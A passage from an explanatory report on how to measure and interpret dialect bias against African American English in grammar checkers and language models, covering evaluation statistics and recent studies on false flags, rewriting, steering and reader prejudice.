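4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

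If the same people wrote both versions of the paired text, evaluators should draw one set of writers in each resample and keep both versions of each sentence together. Resampling single sentences would make the result look more precise than it is. Miller measured this effect on a reading test with several questions per passage, where accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

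#### Tools that give different answers each time

An AI rewriting tool may change "be working" on one run and leave it alone on the next. Miller recommends running each item several times and averaging its scores. In one of his examples, a second run cuts the variance by a third, but unlimited runs would cut it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Running 100 sentences ten times each therefore gives a less precise error rate than running 1,000 sentences once.

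Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature just to reduce noise in its output, since this can change the average result too. It would also mean testing a different tool from the one people use.

### What to report besides the rate

#### Flags per 100 words

A false-positive rate for sentences counts a sentence with five wrong flags the same as a sentence with one. It also doesn't show how many wrong flags a writer sees while using the tool. If the sentences in the example average 12 words and each flagged sentence gets one flag, the checker gives 1.7 wrong flags per 100 words of standard English and 3.3 per 100 words of AAVE. In a 300-word email, that is about 5 wrong flags for standard English and 10 for AAVE.

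Researchers in grammar correction commonly count errors relative to text length. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues, 2020), for example, compares corpora by errors per 10,000 tokens. For writing tools, evaluators should report all flags and wrong flags separately, because the total, unlike the count of wrong flags, doesn't depend on the reference standard.

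#### Results by dialect feature

The 30% false-positive rate for AAVE may conceal large differences between features. For simplicity, suppose each of the 500 clean sentences with dialect grammar contains exactly one of four features:

| Feature in the clean AAVE sentences | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent copula | 112 of 160 | 70% | 62–77% |
| Negative concord | 56 of 140 | 40% | 32–48% |
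| Habitual "be" | 24 of 120 | 20% | 14–28% |
| Completive "done" | 8 of 80 | 10% | 5–19% |
| None of these | 40 of 300 | 13% | 10–18% |

Nearly half of the false positives involve the absent copula. If the checker stopped flagging it in these sentences, the overall AAVE false positive rate would fall from 30% to 16%. Real sentences often contain several features, so evaluators should record which word each flag marks.

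The groups in a breakdown like this are small, which makes the simple interval formula unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against methods that rely on the normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. If the checker flagged none of 20 sentences with completive "done", the simple formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the checker could never flag such a sentence.

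The Wilson interval, used in the table, avoids this and gives 0% to 16% for the same result. For a rate p from n sentences, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

Splitting the results further soon leaves too little text in each group. Four features, four kinds of document and three regions make 48 groups, or about 10 sentences each if the evaluators divide the 500 evenly. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing results by subgroup, lets users set a minimum group size. Evaluators can also estimate all the groups together with a statistical model. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates from such a model for some groups with fewer than 25 observations. Evaluators could use these estimates to decide where to collect more text, but a finding that matters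 to the maker or the public should be based on enough sentences that it doesn't depend on the model.

A long breakdown can also turn up gaps by chance. If evaluators test 20 unrelated features at the 5% level and none has a real gap, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Chandrahas's package includes Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The correction should cover every comparison the evaluators made, including those they left out of the report.

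#### Results by confidence threshold

Many tools calculate a confidence score for each suggestion and show only those that score above a threshold. When a tool based on a language model gives no such score, its makers can generate several corrections of a sentence and keep the edits that appear in enough of them. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that this reduced over-correction. It also notes that a lower threshold might help with missed errors.

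In the running example, the earlier results came from the checker's default threshold. Two other settings might give:

| Threshold | False-positive rate, standard English | False-positive rate, AAVE | Recall, standard English | Recall, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 45% | 90% | 85% |
| Default | 5% | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| High | 1% | 12% | 55% | 48% |

A maker who published only the results for the high threshold could report an AAVE rate of 12%, although most users would have the default setting. Evaluators should report the default setting first and then the others. The full table also shows that at the high threshold, the checker misses more than half of the slips in AAVE.

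#### Changes of meaning and missed slips

The feature with the most false positives may not be the one with the most harmful ones. In the breakdown by feature, the checker seems to handle habitual "be" fairly well, but suppose that 18 of its 24 flags on habitual "be" suggest "is". Those suggestions would change the meaning of 15% of the sentences with the feature, whereas adding a missing copula doesn't change a sentence's meaning. Evaluators should report changes of meaning as a share of the sentences with each feature, and also per 100 sentences of ordinary text, where the feature may be rare.

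Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, used an automatic measure to score how well corrections preserved the meaning of learners' sentences. Such a measure probably would not flag a change from "He be working" to "He is working", since the two sentences share most of their words, so people who know AAVE still have to check whether the meaning has changed.

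Mistakes that the checker misses belong in the report too, because a maker could otherwise get a perfect false-positive rate for AAVE by switching the checker off whenever it detects the dialect. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US standards institute NIST, likewise summarises both false positives and false negatives in face recognition, separately by age, sex and race.

### Difference or ratio

Evaluators can summarise the example's false-positive rates as a difference of 25 percentage points or as a ratio of 6. The difference measures the extra work for the writer, here 25 more wrong flags for every 100 clean sentences. The ratio makes unequal treatment easier to see when both rates are low. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that misses 1% of cases for women and 10% for non-binary people. The difference is only 9 points, but non-binary people are ten times as likely to experience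 the error.

The two summaries can disagree about whether things are improving:

| Threshold | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 points | 3.75 |
| Default | 25 points | 6 |
| High | 11 points | 12 |

A maker who raised the threshold from default to high could correctly say that the gap had more than halved, measured as a difference, while a critic could correctly say that it had doubled, measured as a ratio. The same conflict is familiar in public health. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, explain that the difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions when a disease becomes rarer or more common in both groups.

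Neither summary separates a change in how the tool treats AAVE from a change in how often it flags anything. *Race and Mortality Revisited*, a critique of how researchers measure disparities, gives an example in which lowering a test's cutoff shrinks the difference between two groups' pass rates from 17 points to 8, even though their scores stay the same. Evaluators can test whether a new version of a checker is fairer by comparing it with the old one at thresholds that give both the same false-positive rate on standard English. If the new version has a lower false-positive rate on AAVE at those thresholds, the improvement does not come only from flagging less overall.

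Ratios have two further weaknesses. They are unstable when error rates are near zero. If a checker wrongly flags 1 of 800 sentences in one dialect and 3 of 800 in another, the ratio is 3, although the counts differ by only two sentences. Ratios also depend on which outcome the evaluators count. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, mention a common rule that treats ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 1% of clean standard English sentences and 15% of clean AAVE ones. The ratio of false-positive rates is 15, far outside that range. But the ratio of clean sentences correctly left unflagged, 85% to 99%, is 0.86, which is within it. Halevy and colleagues calculated their ratio for both outcomes.

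The best summary gives the error rates for the two dialects side by side, followed by the difference between them and its uncertainty interval. Readers can calculate the ratio from these rates, so reporting the ratio alone would only lose information.

### How the calculation can mislead

A large test set can still give an imprecise false-positive rate if few of its sentences are clean. One of Halevy and colleagues' test sets had 502 AAVE tweets, but annotators had labelled only 2.5% of them, about 13 tweets, non-toxic. If a classifier flagged 6 of those 13, its false-positive rate would be 46%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 23% to 71%. Readers can spot this problem only if evaluators publish the number of clean sentences next to the rate.

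Precision falls when a smaller share of sentences contain errors, even if the tool behaves the same way. If only 50 of the 1,000 standard English sentences in the example had errors, the checker would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950. Its precision would drop from 80% to about 46%, close to the figure for AAVE. When Flachs and colleagues tested this by adding and removing correct sentences, precision changed sharply and recall stayed the same. F0.5 depends on precision, so it has the same weakness. A gap in precision or F0.5 without a gap in false-positive rate or recall suggests that the dialect samples differ in their share of sentences with errors.

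Error rates can differ by dialect because the samples contain different mixes of writing. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 10% of clean sentences in text messages and 2% in reports, whatever the dialect. If messages make up 80% of the AAVE sentences and 20% of the standard English ones, the false-positive rate will be 8.4% for AAVE and 3.6% for standard English. The gap disappears when evaluators compare messages with messages and reports with reports. It also disappears when they give both kinds of writing equal weight in each dialect, which makes both rates 6%.

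*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) recommends weighted comparisons of this kind alongside the ordinary results for each group. The unweighted figures still matter because, if AAVE writers do use the tool mostly for messages, 8.4% is the rate they experience. Evaluators should also avoid weighting by features of the dialect itself, such as the number of absent copulas, because that would remove the effect they are trying to measure.

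A scoring program that counts every mismatch with the reference as an error can penalize many good corrections. Labib and colleagues looked at 1,730 corrections by a version of GPT-4o that didn't match the reference. Two other language models judged which correction was better, and people settled their disagreements. The reference was better in only 26% of cases. The texts were mostly by English learners, and the share could be quite different for AAVE. Evaluators can check by having AAVE speakers judge a sample of the supposed false positives in both dialects. Leaving this to a language model would be risky, because it may favor whichever version is closer to standard English.

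Some other problems are easy to check for:

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The checker flags "be" in "I be working wiht kids" and misses the typo, but gets credit for flagging the sentence | Recall falls when evaluators count only flags on the slip itself |
| One set has more slips of a kind that the tool catches easily, such as misspellings | The recall gap changes when evaluators compare the same kinds of slip |
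| One set has longer sentences, which give the tool more chances to flag something | The gap is smaller per 100 words than per sentence |
| One set has more reference corrections, which makes a match more likely | The gap changes when evaluators score against one annotator at a time |

The number of references can greatly affect a system's score. Flachs and colleagues trained a system on some of their website text and tested it on the rest. On ordinary commercial and personal sites, its F0.5 was 0.32 when they scored it against each of two annotators separately and averaged the results, and 0.48 when it could match either annotator.

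Evaluators can also test the calculation by splitting the standard English writers into two groups at random and comparing their false-positive rates. The gap should usually be close to zero. If they repeat the split many times and far more than 5% of the gaps are significant, the intervals are too narrow, perhaps because the calculation treats sentences by the same writer as independent.

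## What tests of writing tools and language models have found so far

The most important figure for writing tools is the false-positive rate by dialect, and searches in late 2026 found none published for any named commercial grammar checker. A maker may have measured one privately, or the searches may have missed a study. The closest evidence comes from one small test of four checkers and from larger studies of language models, mostly on tasks other than checking grammar.

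### Tests of commercial checkers

Behrens, Chirinos and colleagues (2016), in *Academic English and Language-Related Technology*, ran six AAVE sentences through four checkers: Ginger, Microsoft Word 2010, GrammarBase and PaperRater. Ginger flagged five of the sentences and GrammarBase flagged none. Three checkers flagged "She doesn't want none", "They gonna be there" and "It do make sense", but only one flagged "She walk to the store". All the suggested replacements were in standard English, and none came with an explanation.

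This test can't measure a false-positive gap, because it included no correct standard English sentences for comparison. Behrens and colleagues also tested eight other sentences with problems that teachers often correct. Only one checker caught the subject-verb agreement error in that set, and the researchers suggest that checkers treat the same error more strictly in AAVE. But "She walk to the store" also got a flag from only one checker, and each pattern had just one sentence. Even if the six AAVE sentences were a random sample, five flags out of six would fit a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. A program that never flagged anything would look perfectly fair to AAVE on this test, as GrammarBase does. All four versions tested are at least ten years old.

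A later study, by Dodigovic and Tovmasyan (2021), tested Grammarly on writing by people learning English. Editing Research's *Should Editors Use Grammarly* (2022) reports that Grammarly was 66% accurate when compared with an English professor and three graduate students. It found less than a quarter of the omitted verbs that they marked, but agreed with them on 88.6% of verb tense errors. "She happy" also lacks a verb, so Grammarly may have flagged absent copulas less often than one would guess. A test on learners' writing can't confirm that or show how Grammarly handled habitual "be".

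*Analyzing the Use of AI Writing Assistants in Generating Texts* (Lee, 2024) cites reports that Grammarly's American English settings mark forms from other varieties as errors, but gives no rates. Lee's own test covered text generation rather than grammar checking. She asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write for readers of ten varieties of English, and only six of the 60 drafts attempted a dialect. None attempted AAVE, but the AAVE prompt asked for a personal statement for graduate study, which many AAVE speakers would write in standard English anyway.

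According to *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring*, earlier research found that essay-scoring software penalises some varieties of English more for nonstandard forms than for other weaknesses in the writing. But a score for a whole essay doesn't show which sentences the software marked down.

Outsiders with a good set of paired sentences could measure some of the missing false-positive rates. Five of the eight writing-feedback programs that Hamilton and McMahon compared, including Grammarly, checked at least some text for free. The other three had no free version, and two of those offered no trial before purchase.

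The makers of writing tools could measure errors by dialect more easily than outside researchers. According to Grammarly's *Our commitment to the responsible innovation and development of AI*, the company's data sets undergo "bias and fairness evaluations", but the statement gives no error rates by dialect. It does say that Grammarly worked on gender bias in its autocorrect and shared the lessons on its blog.

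### How six language models continue AAVE

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, a July 2026 study. It tested whether six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, favor standard English even when the preceding text is in AAVE.

To build a corpus called REAL-AAE, the researchers took 17,495 tweets of at least ten words from TwitterAAE and had a version of Google's Gemini 3 translate each one into standard English and then back into AAVE. After dropping 16 failed translations, they had 17,479 triplets, each with an original tweet, a standard English version and a second AAVE version. If a model treats the two AAVE versions differently, the translator may have changed more than the dialect.

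Three AAVE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of the triplets. In 91.3% of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the standard English version kept the tweet's meaning. This figure does not measure how many translations were accurate.

For the main test, the researchers split each tweet and its translation into an opening and an ending. After the AAVE opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six models preferred the ending "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

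One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model finds text more predictable. All six models found the standard English endings more predictable, whether the opening was in standard English or AAVE. In a separate multiple-choice test, the models had to pick the ending that best followed the opening. The table shows how often they picked the AAVE ending after an AAVE opening, in the main audit and in a later test on 2,000 pairs:

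| Model | Main audit | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 63.4% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 50.5% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.6% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 43.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-4 | 40.1% | 39.3% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 30.4% | 32.6% |

In the main audit, four models usually chose standard English, DeepSeek-R1 split its choices evenly, and Gemma-3 usually chose AAVE. In the later test, all six usually chose standard English.

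Gemma-3's 20-point drop is too large to be due to chance, because a random sample of 2,000 pairs should give a result within about 2 points of the true rate. The researchers say only that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. For each of the six models, another of their measures, log-probability bias, was the same to one decimal place in both parts of the study, so the drop more likely came from how they ran the multiple-choice test than from which tweets they used.

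The choices also depended on where the researchers cut the tweets. When they moved the cut, Phi-4's share of AAVE choices rose from 40% to 60%, and the other models also chose AAVE more than half the time with at least one of the alternative cuts. The researchers think this happened because endings from the other version no longer fitted the opening and repeated or skipped words at the join, which made them easy to reject. They therefore rely mainly on log-probability bias:

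log-probability bias = standard English advantage after a standard English opening + standard English advantage after an AAVE opening

Each advantage is the log-probability of the standard English ending minus that of the AAVE ending. A positive total doesn't prove that a model prefers standard English after AAVE. A model with an advantage of 80 after a standard English opening and −20 after an AAVE one would favor the ending that matches the opening's dialect both times and still score 60, about the same as Phi-4. The perplexity results are better evidence for the study's main claim.

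Some of the preference may have little to do with dialect. In one tweet, the original ending has "less Then 1 Minute" and "Hang Upp", while the translation has "less than one minute" and "hang up". Mistral preferred the translation, but preferring "than" to "Then" is not a judgement about AAVE grammar. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of an older set of paired tweets, because the translators were told to change vocabulary and formality along with the grammar. Gemini also tidied the tweets as it translated them, so REAL-AAE probably shares this weakness.

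#### Choosing an ending is not flagging an error

None of these tests asked a model to correct text, so the word "correct" in the study's title overstates what was tested. A model may assign a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" and still leave "Imma stay in my room" unchanged when a user asks it to fix typos. Gemma-3, which chose the most AAVE endings in the main audit, might rewrite all of them if told to correct the grammar. The results are more relevant to tools that suggest the next few words or rewrite whole sentences, because those tools have to choose new wording.

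The study also bears on tone advice, because the models labelled each tweet's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers looked at tweets for which a model gave both AAVE versions the same label and the annotators found the second version natural. Depending on the model, the standard English version received a different label for 13% to 48% of these tweets.

The researchers checked the translations with a separate sentiment program, which labelled 19% of the original tweets positive, compared with 25% of the standard English versions. The translator may have made some tweets more cheerful. But if the difference comes from dialect, a tone checker could label friendly messages in AAVE as cold.

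#### Which features mattered most

The researchers sorted the tweets by dialect feature, using a list adapted from Harris and colleagues. For all six models, log-probability bias was highest in tweets with sentence-level patterns, mainly negative concord such as "ain't nobody". Preverbal markers, as in "she done finished", had a fairly strong effect, while habitual "be" and auxiliary forms such as "we was" had smaller ones.

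This comparison used different tweets, so it can't isolate the effect of negative concord. Tweets with that feature might also have more unusual spellings or longer endings, and a longer ending can produce a larger score because the log-probabilities of its words add up. A stronger test would change only the negative words in each tweet.

### Steering the models towards AAVE

The researchers also tried to reduce the preference without retraining the models. Their method, activation steering, changes the numbers that a model calculates internally as it processes text:

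1. They ran 7,000 pairs of AAVE and standard English openings through the model, subtracted the standard English activations from the AAVE ones and averaged the differences. The result is a "dialect direction".
2. They added noise to the AAVE features in another 1,200 tweets, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They picked the four layers where this did most to bring back a preference for AAVE endings.
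3. While the model was running, they added the dialect direction to those four layers, with more weight on the layers that had mattered most.

Steering increased the share of AAVE endings chosen after AAVE openings by 18 to 24 percentage points. Fine-tuning increased it by 6 to 12 points, four worked examples in the prompt by 5 to 10, and an instruction to treat the dialects as equivalent by 2 to 6. After standard English openings, the steered models chose standard English endings about as often as before. Even DeepSeek-R1, which chose the most AAVE endings after steering, still picked the standard English ending for about a third of the AAVE openings.

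Three AAVE speakers on the team then compared steered and unsteered endings for 200 AAVE openings, without knowing which was which. They judged the steered ending a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the unsteered one 10% of the time. They also found the AAVE exaggerated in 35% of the unsteered endings, compared with 5% of the steered ones. So instead of falling back on standard English, the unsteered models sometimes produced a poor imitation of AAVE, which could be more insulting than a correction.

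A toolmaker can use steering only with access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model usually lacks. A grammar checker also has a different goal. It should leave a writer's AAVE alone, and nobody has tested whether steering helps a model do that.

### Rewriting other varieties of English

*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) tested a task much closer to what writing tools do, but did not include AAVE. Five small open-weight models rewrote 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, 951 of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English and 539 in American English.

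Each model rewrote every text three times, once with instructions to make it more professional and grammatically correct, once to improve its clarity and grammar, and once to improve both while preserving the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions. A program then searched the 22,350 rewrites for 108 markers of the three varieties. In one example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became "Please complete the task & respond promptly".

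The "professional" instruction removed more than half of the markers:

| Kind of marker | Example | Markers erased |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "kindly" | 708 of 990 (71.5%) |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 467 of 830 (56.3%) |
| Vocabulary | "prepone" (move to an earlier time) | 482 of 1,300 (37.1%) |
| All | | 1,657 of 3,120 (53.1%) |

Navneet and colleagues also give an overall erasure rate of 10.26%, well below the lowest rate in the table, 37.1%. The table's rates are calculated over markers, whereas the 10.26% is an average over texts and over all three instructions. It also seems to include texts with no markers, which count as zero. The corpus has only 624 markers in 1,490 texts, so most texts have none. If 22% of the texts had markers and lost 53% of them, the average across all texts would be 0.22 × 53%, or 11.7%, close to the 11.6% that the study reports for the "professional"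 instruction.

This explanation conflicts with the study's own description, in which every text had at least one marker and the calculation excluded texts without any. The averages for the three instructions also come to 9.7%, not 10.26%. The 53% figure is more informative for someone whose writing contains these markers.

Average erasure was 11.6% when the models were asked for professional writing and 8.2% when they were asked to preserve regional expressions, which Navneet and colleagues describe as a 29% reduction. But the second instruction both adds the request to preserve regional expressions and drops the request for professional writing. The instruction to improve clarity and grammar is a fairer comparison, and its average was 9.3%, so asking the models to preserve regional expressions reduced erasure by only about 12%. Forcing the models to copy the markers worked better, reducing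 erasure by 47% in a trial on 200 texts.

Under the "professional" instruction, the models ranged from 3.5% for Qwen3-8B to 20.5% for Mistral-7B. But Qwen3-8B's rewrites were the least similar in meaning to the originals, so it may have kept the markers while damaging other parts of the text.

It is also unclear how many of these changes were specific to regional English. A model that makes an email more professional will replace many American phrases too, and the study didn't count those. If the model had replaced half of comparable American expressions, a 53% erasure rate would be much weaker evidence of unequal treatment. Some writers who ask for a professional tone may also want "kindly" replaced.

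### What polishing removes

A writing tool can also change how a message comes across without changing its basic meaning. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had four open-weight models polish messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress. Classifiers then rated the original and polished versions to estimate how much of each quality a reader could still detect.

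Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% of the words and word pieces when asked to polish a message without changing its meaning. Afterwards, the classifier's toxicity ratings matched the human ratings only 42% as well as before, and its politeness ratings matched 67% as well. Qwen3-14B changed 10% and kept at least 94% of every social quality tested. The loss came mostly from the harshest messages. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, and repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that contained that.

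Chen and Chen's results suggest another way that polishing could affect AAVE writers more, though the study didn't measure dialect. In the paired tweets that Deas and colleagues collected, the AAVE versions contained more words from a list of potentially toxic terms. A tool that removes such words would change more of the AAVE tweets, even if it left the grammar alone. It might also remove words that the writer meant affectionately.

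When asked to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, the models changed just 2% to 6% of the text, and the ratings hardly moved. This is reassuring about tone, but such small edits can still remove dialect features. In a 60-word email, changing "be working" to "is working" replaces less than 2% of the text but removes the habitual meaning. Adding "is" to "She happy" would count as no change, because Chen and Chen measure only how much of the original text disappears. Evaluators need to check for particular dialect features, since a tool can remove all of them while changing little of the text.

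### Reward models as a possible cause

After the main part of a language model's training, developers often use a reward model, a separate program trained on people's choices between answers, to score the language model's writing. They then train the language model to produce text that scores higher. If the reward model gives AAVE lower scores, the language model may learn to avoid it.

*Dialect vs Demographics* describes a 2025 study by Mire and others, which found that reward models often gave lower scores to AAVE texts. Their accuracy on these texts was about 4% lower on average, and they also steered conversations towards standard English.

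This could help explain why a rewriting tool replaces AAVE, but nobody has traced a particular tool's edits to its reward model. The same preference could arise earlier in training, because ordinary training text contains little AAVE. The six models in the REAL-AAE study had all been through further training, so their results can't separate the two causes. Researchers could test a model before and after the reward stage. If its preference for standard English grows, the reward model is probably contributing, and changing it might be cheaper than collecting much more AAVE for the main training.

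### Different triggers need different repairs

Harris and colleagues tested older toxicity classifiers and found that profanity triggered many of the flags, while the four categories of AAVE grammar had similar flag rates. The REAL-AAE researchers used almost the same four categories, and negative concord stood out for every model. Behrens and colleagues tested four checkers, and three flagged the example of negative concord, but a single sentence is weak evidence.

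The contrast is plausible, because toxicity classifiers are designed to detect offence, while grammar checkers and models trained mostly on standard English respond to sentence structure. But the results are hard to compare directly, because Harris and colleagues measured how often a classifier flagged a tweet, while the REAL-AAE study measured how strongly a model preferred one ending to another. Törnberg also found that recent language models rated AAVE messages as more toxic when the added features were mostly grammatical, so the contrast may partly reflect a difference between older classifiers and newer language models.

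If grammar is the main trigger in writing tools, the repairs that suit toxicity classifiers will help only partly. A developer can teach a classifier that a particular word is often harmless, and most people would agree that this makes it more accurate. Teaching a grammar checker to accept "I don't never have no problems" makes it more accurate for someone writing in AAVE but less useful for someone who wants standard English. The developer therefore needs to know whether the writer wants standard English, as well as which feature caused the flag.

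Speakers of other vernacular dialects also use negative concord, so a comparison of AAVE with standard English will miss many of the writers a checker flags for it. Reporting results for each feature would help them too.

The feature a tool is most likely to change when it appears may not account for the most wrong changes overall, either. Suppose a tool changes negative concord 90% of the time and the absent copula 40% of the time, but a typical writer uses the first once a month and the second ten times. The tool will then make about one change a month to negative concord and four to the absent copula. To decide what to fix first, a toolmaker needs to know how often each feature appears in its users' writing. The existing studies can't provide that because they rely mostly on tweets.

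## Weighing wrong corrections against missed ones

A wrong suggestion may waste half a second of a writer's time, or it may change the meaning of a message without the writer noticing. A missed correction may not matter in a text to a friend, but it could count against someone in a job application. Error rates count all these mistakes equally. To weigh them properly, evaluators need to know how corrections affect the people who receive them and how readers treat AAVE that no tool has corrected.

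### How Black users describe being corrected

For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black American users of writing tools. Each participant spent three minutes in Google Docs writing up a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend, then discussed how the software had marked it. The interviewer also gave the story to ChatGPT, asked it to add ten sentences in the same tone and vernacular, and discussed the result with the participant.

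Many of the complaints were about autocorrect, which changed slang in messages to friends and family that people then had to change back. One participant expected a tool to turn "fleek" (from "on fleek", meaning perfect) into "flake". Others said that software underlined their own names or those common among Black people. One woman said of the red underline, "I hate it, absolutely hate it", and said it made her self-conscious about using the underlined word. Another said that the corrections make people feel they don't know how to talk properly. Several concluded that nobody had built these tools with them in mind.

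Participants also had mixed reactions to ChatGPT's attempts at AAVE. One gave it an "A for effort", while another compared its slang to films from the 1970s and called the continuation almost disrespectful. A few thought a tool that could converse in AAVE would be more inclusive.

Many of the same people valued help in sounding professional, especially in emails to colleagues and business contacts. One thought a text generator could help job applicants get past screening software. Another said that people turn to Grammarly to sound more intelligent and end up sounding "like a Caucasian person", so a writer can want a correction and still dislike what it implies.

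The study can't show how common these reactions are. Basoah and colleagues recruited through the lead researcher's social media, large group chats and university channels, and asked participants to pass the invitation on. Twelve of the 13 were under 35, and ten had at least a bachelor's degree. The interviewers asked about Black American culture before asking how well the tools fitted it, which may have brought bad experiences to mind. The study also didn't measure how many suggestions were wrong. Most of the quoted complaints concern slang and names, so they are weaker evidence about flags on grammar such as habitual "be".

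#### When people want a tool to write AAVE

A larger survey suggests that preferences depend on the setting. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans familiar with AAVE which variety a language model should use in situations such as completing an email or text message, or answering a customer. They could choose standard English, AAVE, automatic matching of the user's variety, a user-controlled switch, or no preference.

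Standard English was the most popular choice for email. Across the scenarios, most people wanted either standard English or the switch, though automatic matching was more acceptable in text messages. The survey covered only what a model should write, so it doesn't show what people want left alone. Someone who wants an email completed in standard English may still object when the software flags a habitual "be" they typed themselves.

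Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans rate passages that either a person or one of three language models had continued, without telling them which. The raters found the models' AAVE about as authentic as the human AAVE, and did not find it mocking or offensive. These models may have been received better than ChatGPT partly because the researchers had given them several examples of real AAVE, and partly because the raters were judging strangers' words, whereas ChatGPT had continued the participants' own stories. The participant who called ChatGPT's continuation almost disrespectful also disliked having a machine repeat her community's language back to her, so a more accurate imitation might not have satisfied her.

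### What an uncorrected feature can cost

The dispute over teaching standard English depends partly on how readers react to AAVE. Johnson and VanBrackle (2012), in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, tested this on an essay exam that students at Georgia's public universities had to pass to continue their studies. They removed the surface errors from three old exam essays (one weak, one middling and one strong), then made three versions of each by inserting eight errors typical of AAVE speakers, of people writing in a second language, or of standard English writers. They put the nine essays in the normal marking queue, so the raters didn't know they were part of a study. After removing repeat ratings by the same person, they had 358 ratings.

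The table compares the odds that a rater failed the AAVE version with the odds for the other versions of the same essay:

| Essay | Compared with second-language errors | Compared with standard English errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.2 times | about 2.1 times |
| Middling | 7.6 times | 6.1 times |
| Strong | 4.2 times | 9.1 times |

The 2.1 follows from two other ratios in the paper. The other five differences were significant, but the paper does not list this one among them.

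Johnson and VanBrackle describe these figures as how many times "as likely" an essay was to fail, but the figures are odds ratios, which overstate the difference in likelihood. If 20% of raters failed the standard English version of the middling essay, the odds of failing would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 6.1 gives odds of about 1.5, so 60% of raters would fail the AAVE version, three times as many. The consequences for a student could still be severe. Two of three raters had to pass an essay, so if they judged independently, the chance of failing the exam would rise from about 10% to 65%.

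The errors were not equally serious, however. The standard English version of the middling essay had misspellings, stray commas and a sentence that ended with a preposition, while the AAVE version had "hisself" and several nonstandard verb forms. Some raters may mind nonstandard verbs more than stray commas. Some of the errors in the AAVE version, such as "Study's have shown", were ordinary punctuation slips rather than features of the dialect.

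The second-language versions are a fairer comparison because they also contained conspicuous grammar errors, such as "how disciplined are you" in the middle of a statement. Raters still failed the AAVE versions more often. Johnson and VanBrackle suggest that raters make allowances for learners but see AAVE as carelessness, or as a refusal to write standard English. They also cite research in which business readers reacted most strongly to errors associated with nonstandard dialects.

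A checker that flagged the AAVE features in these essays would have helped the students, even though each flag would be a false positive by the rules of their own dialect.

#### When the reader is a machine

Employers and schools also use software to read what people write. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 language models, including versions of GPT-2 and GPT-4. The researchers gave the models texts in AAVE or standard English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models associated AAVE with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "aggressive". In hypothetical decisions, they matched AAVE speakers to less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

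Hofmann and colleagues tested eight dialect features separately, including habitual "be" and the absent copula. Each one triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more features triggered stronger ones. A writer might therefore benefit from correcting even some of these features. Training on human feedback made the models describe African Americans favorably when asked directly, but it didn't remove the prejudice against the dialect.

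*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found the same prejudice in three newer models, all from 2024. The models rated 2,019 AAVE tweets and their standard English versions on 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness. When they were given one tweet at a time, they rated the AAVE versions worse on nearly every trait, mostly by small or moderate amounts. The gaps generally grew when the models were given both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 they grew by about half on average. Software that ranks job applicants may make similar comparisons.

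Kondapally and colleagues then trained one of the models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This narrowed the gap on about half of the traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but widened it on others. Crowd workers wrote the standard English versions and may have changed more than the dialect, so part of the original gap could reflect differences in tone or spelling.

Automated tools don't always penalise AAVE. Siedahmed and colleagues had GPT-4o score 394 answers to maths questions from 0 to 4. The answers came from schools with many African American students, and each contained negative concord, habitual "be", "done" used for "did", or a verb form such as "they is". GPT-4o also scored a copy of each answer with only that feature changed to standard English. The originals scored 0.02 points lower on average than the copies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower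 to 0.09 higher.

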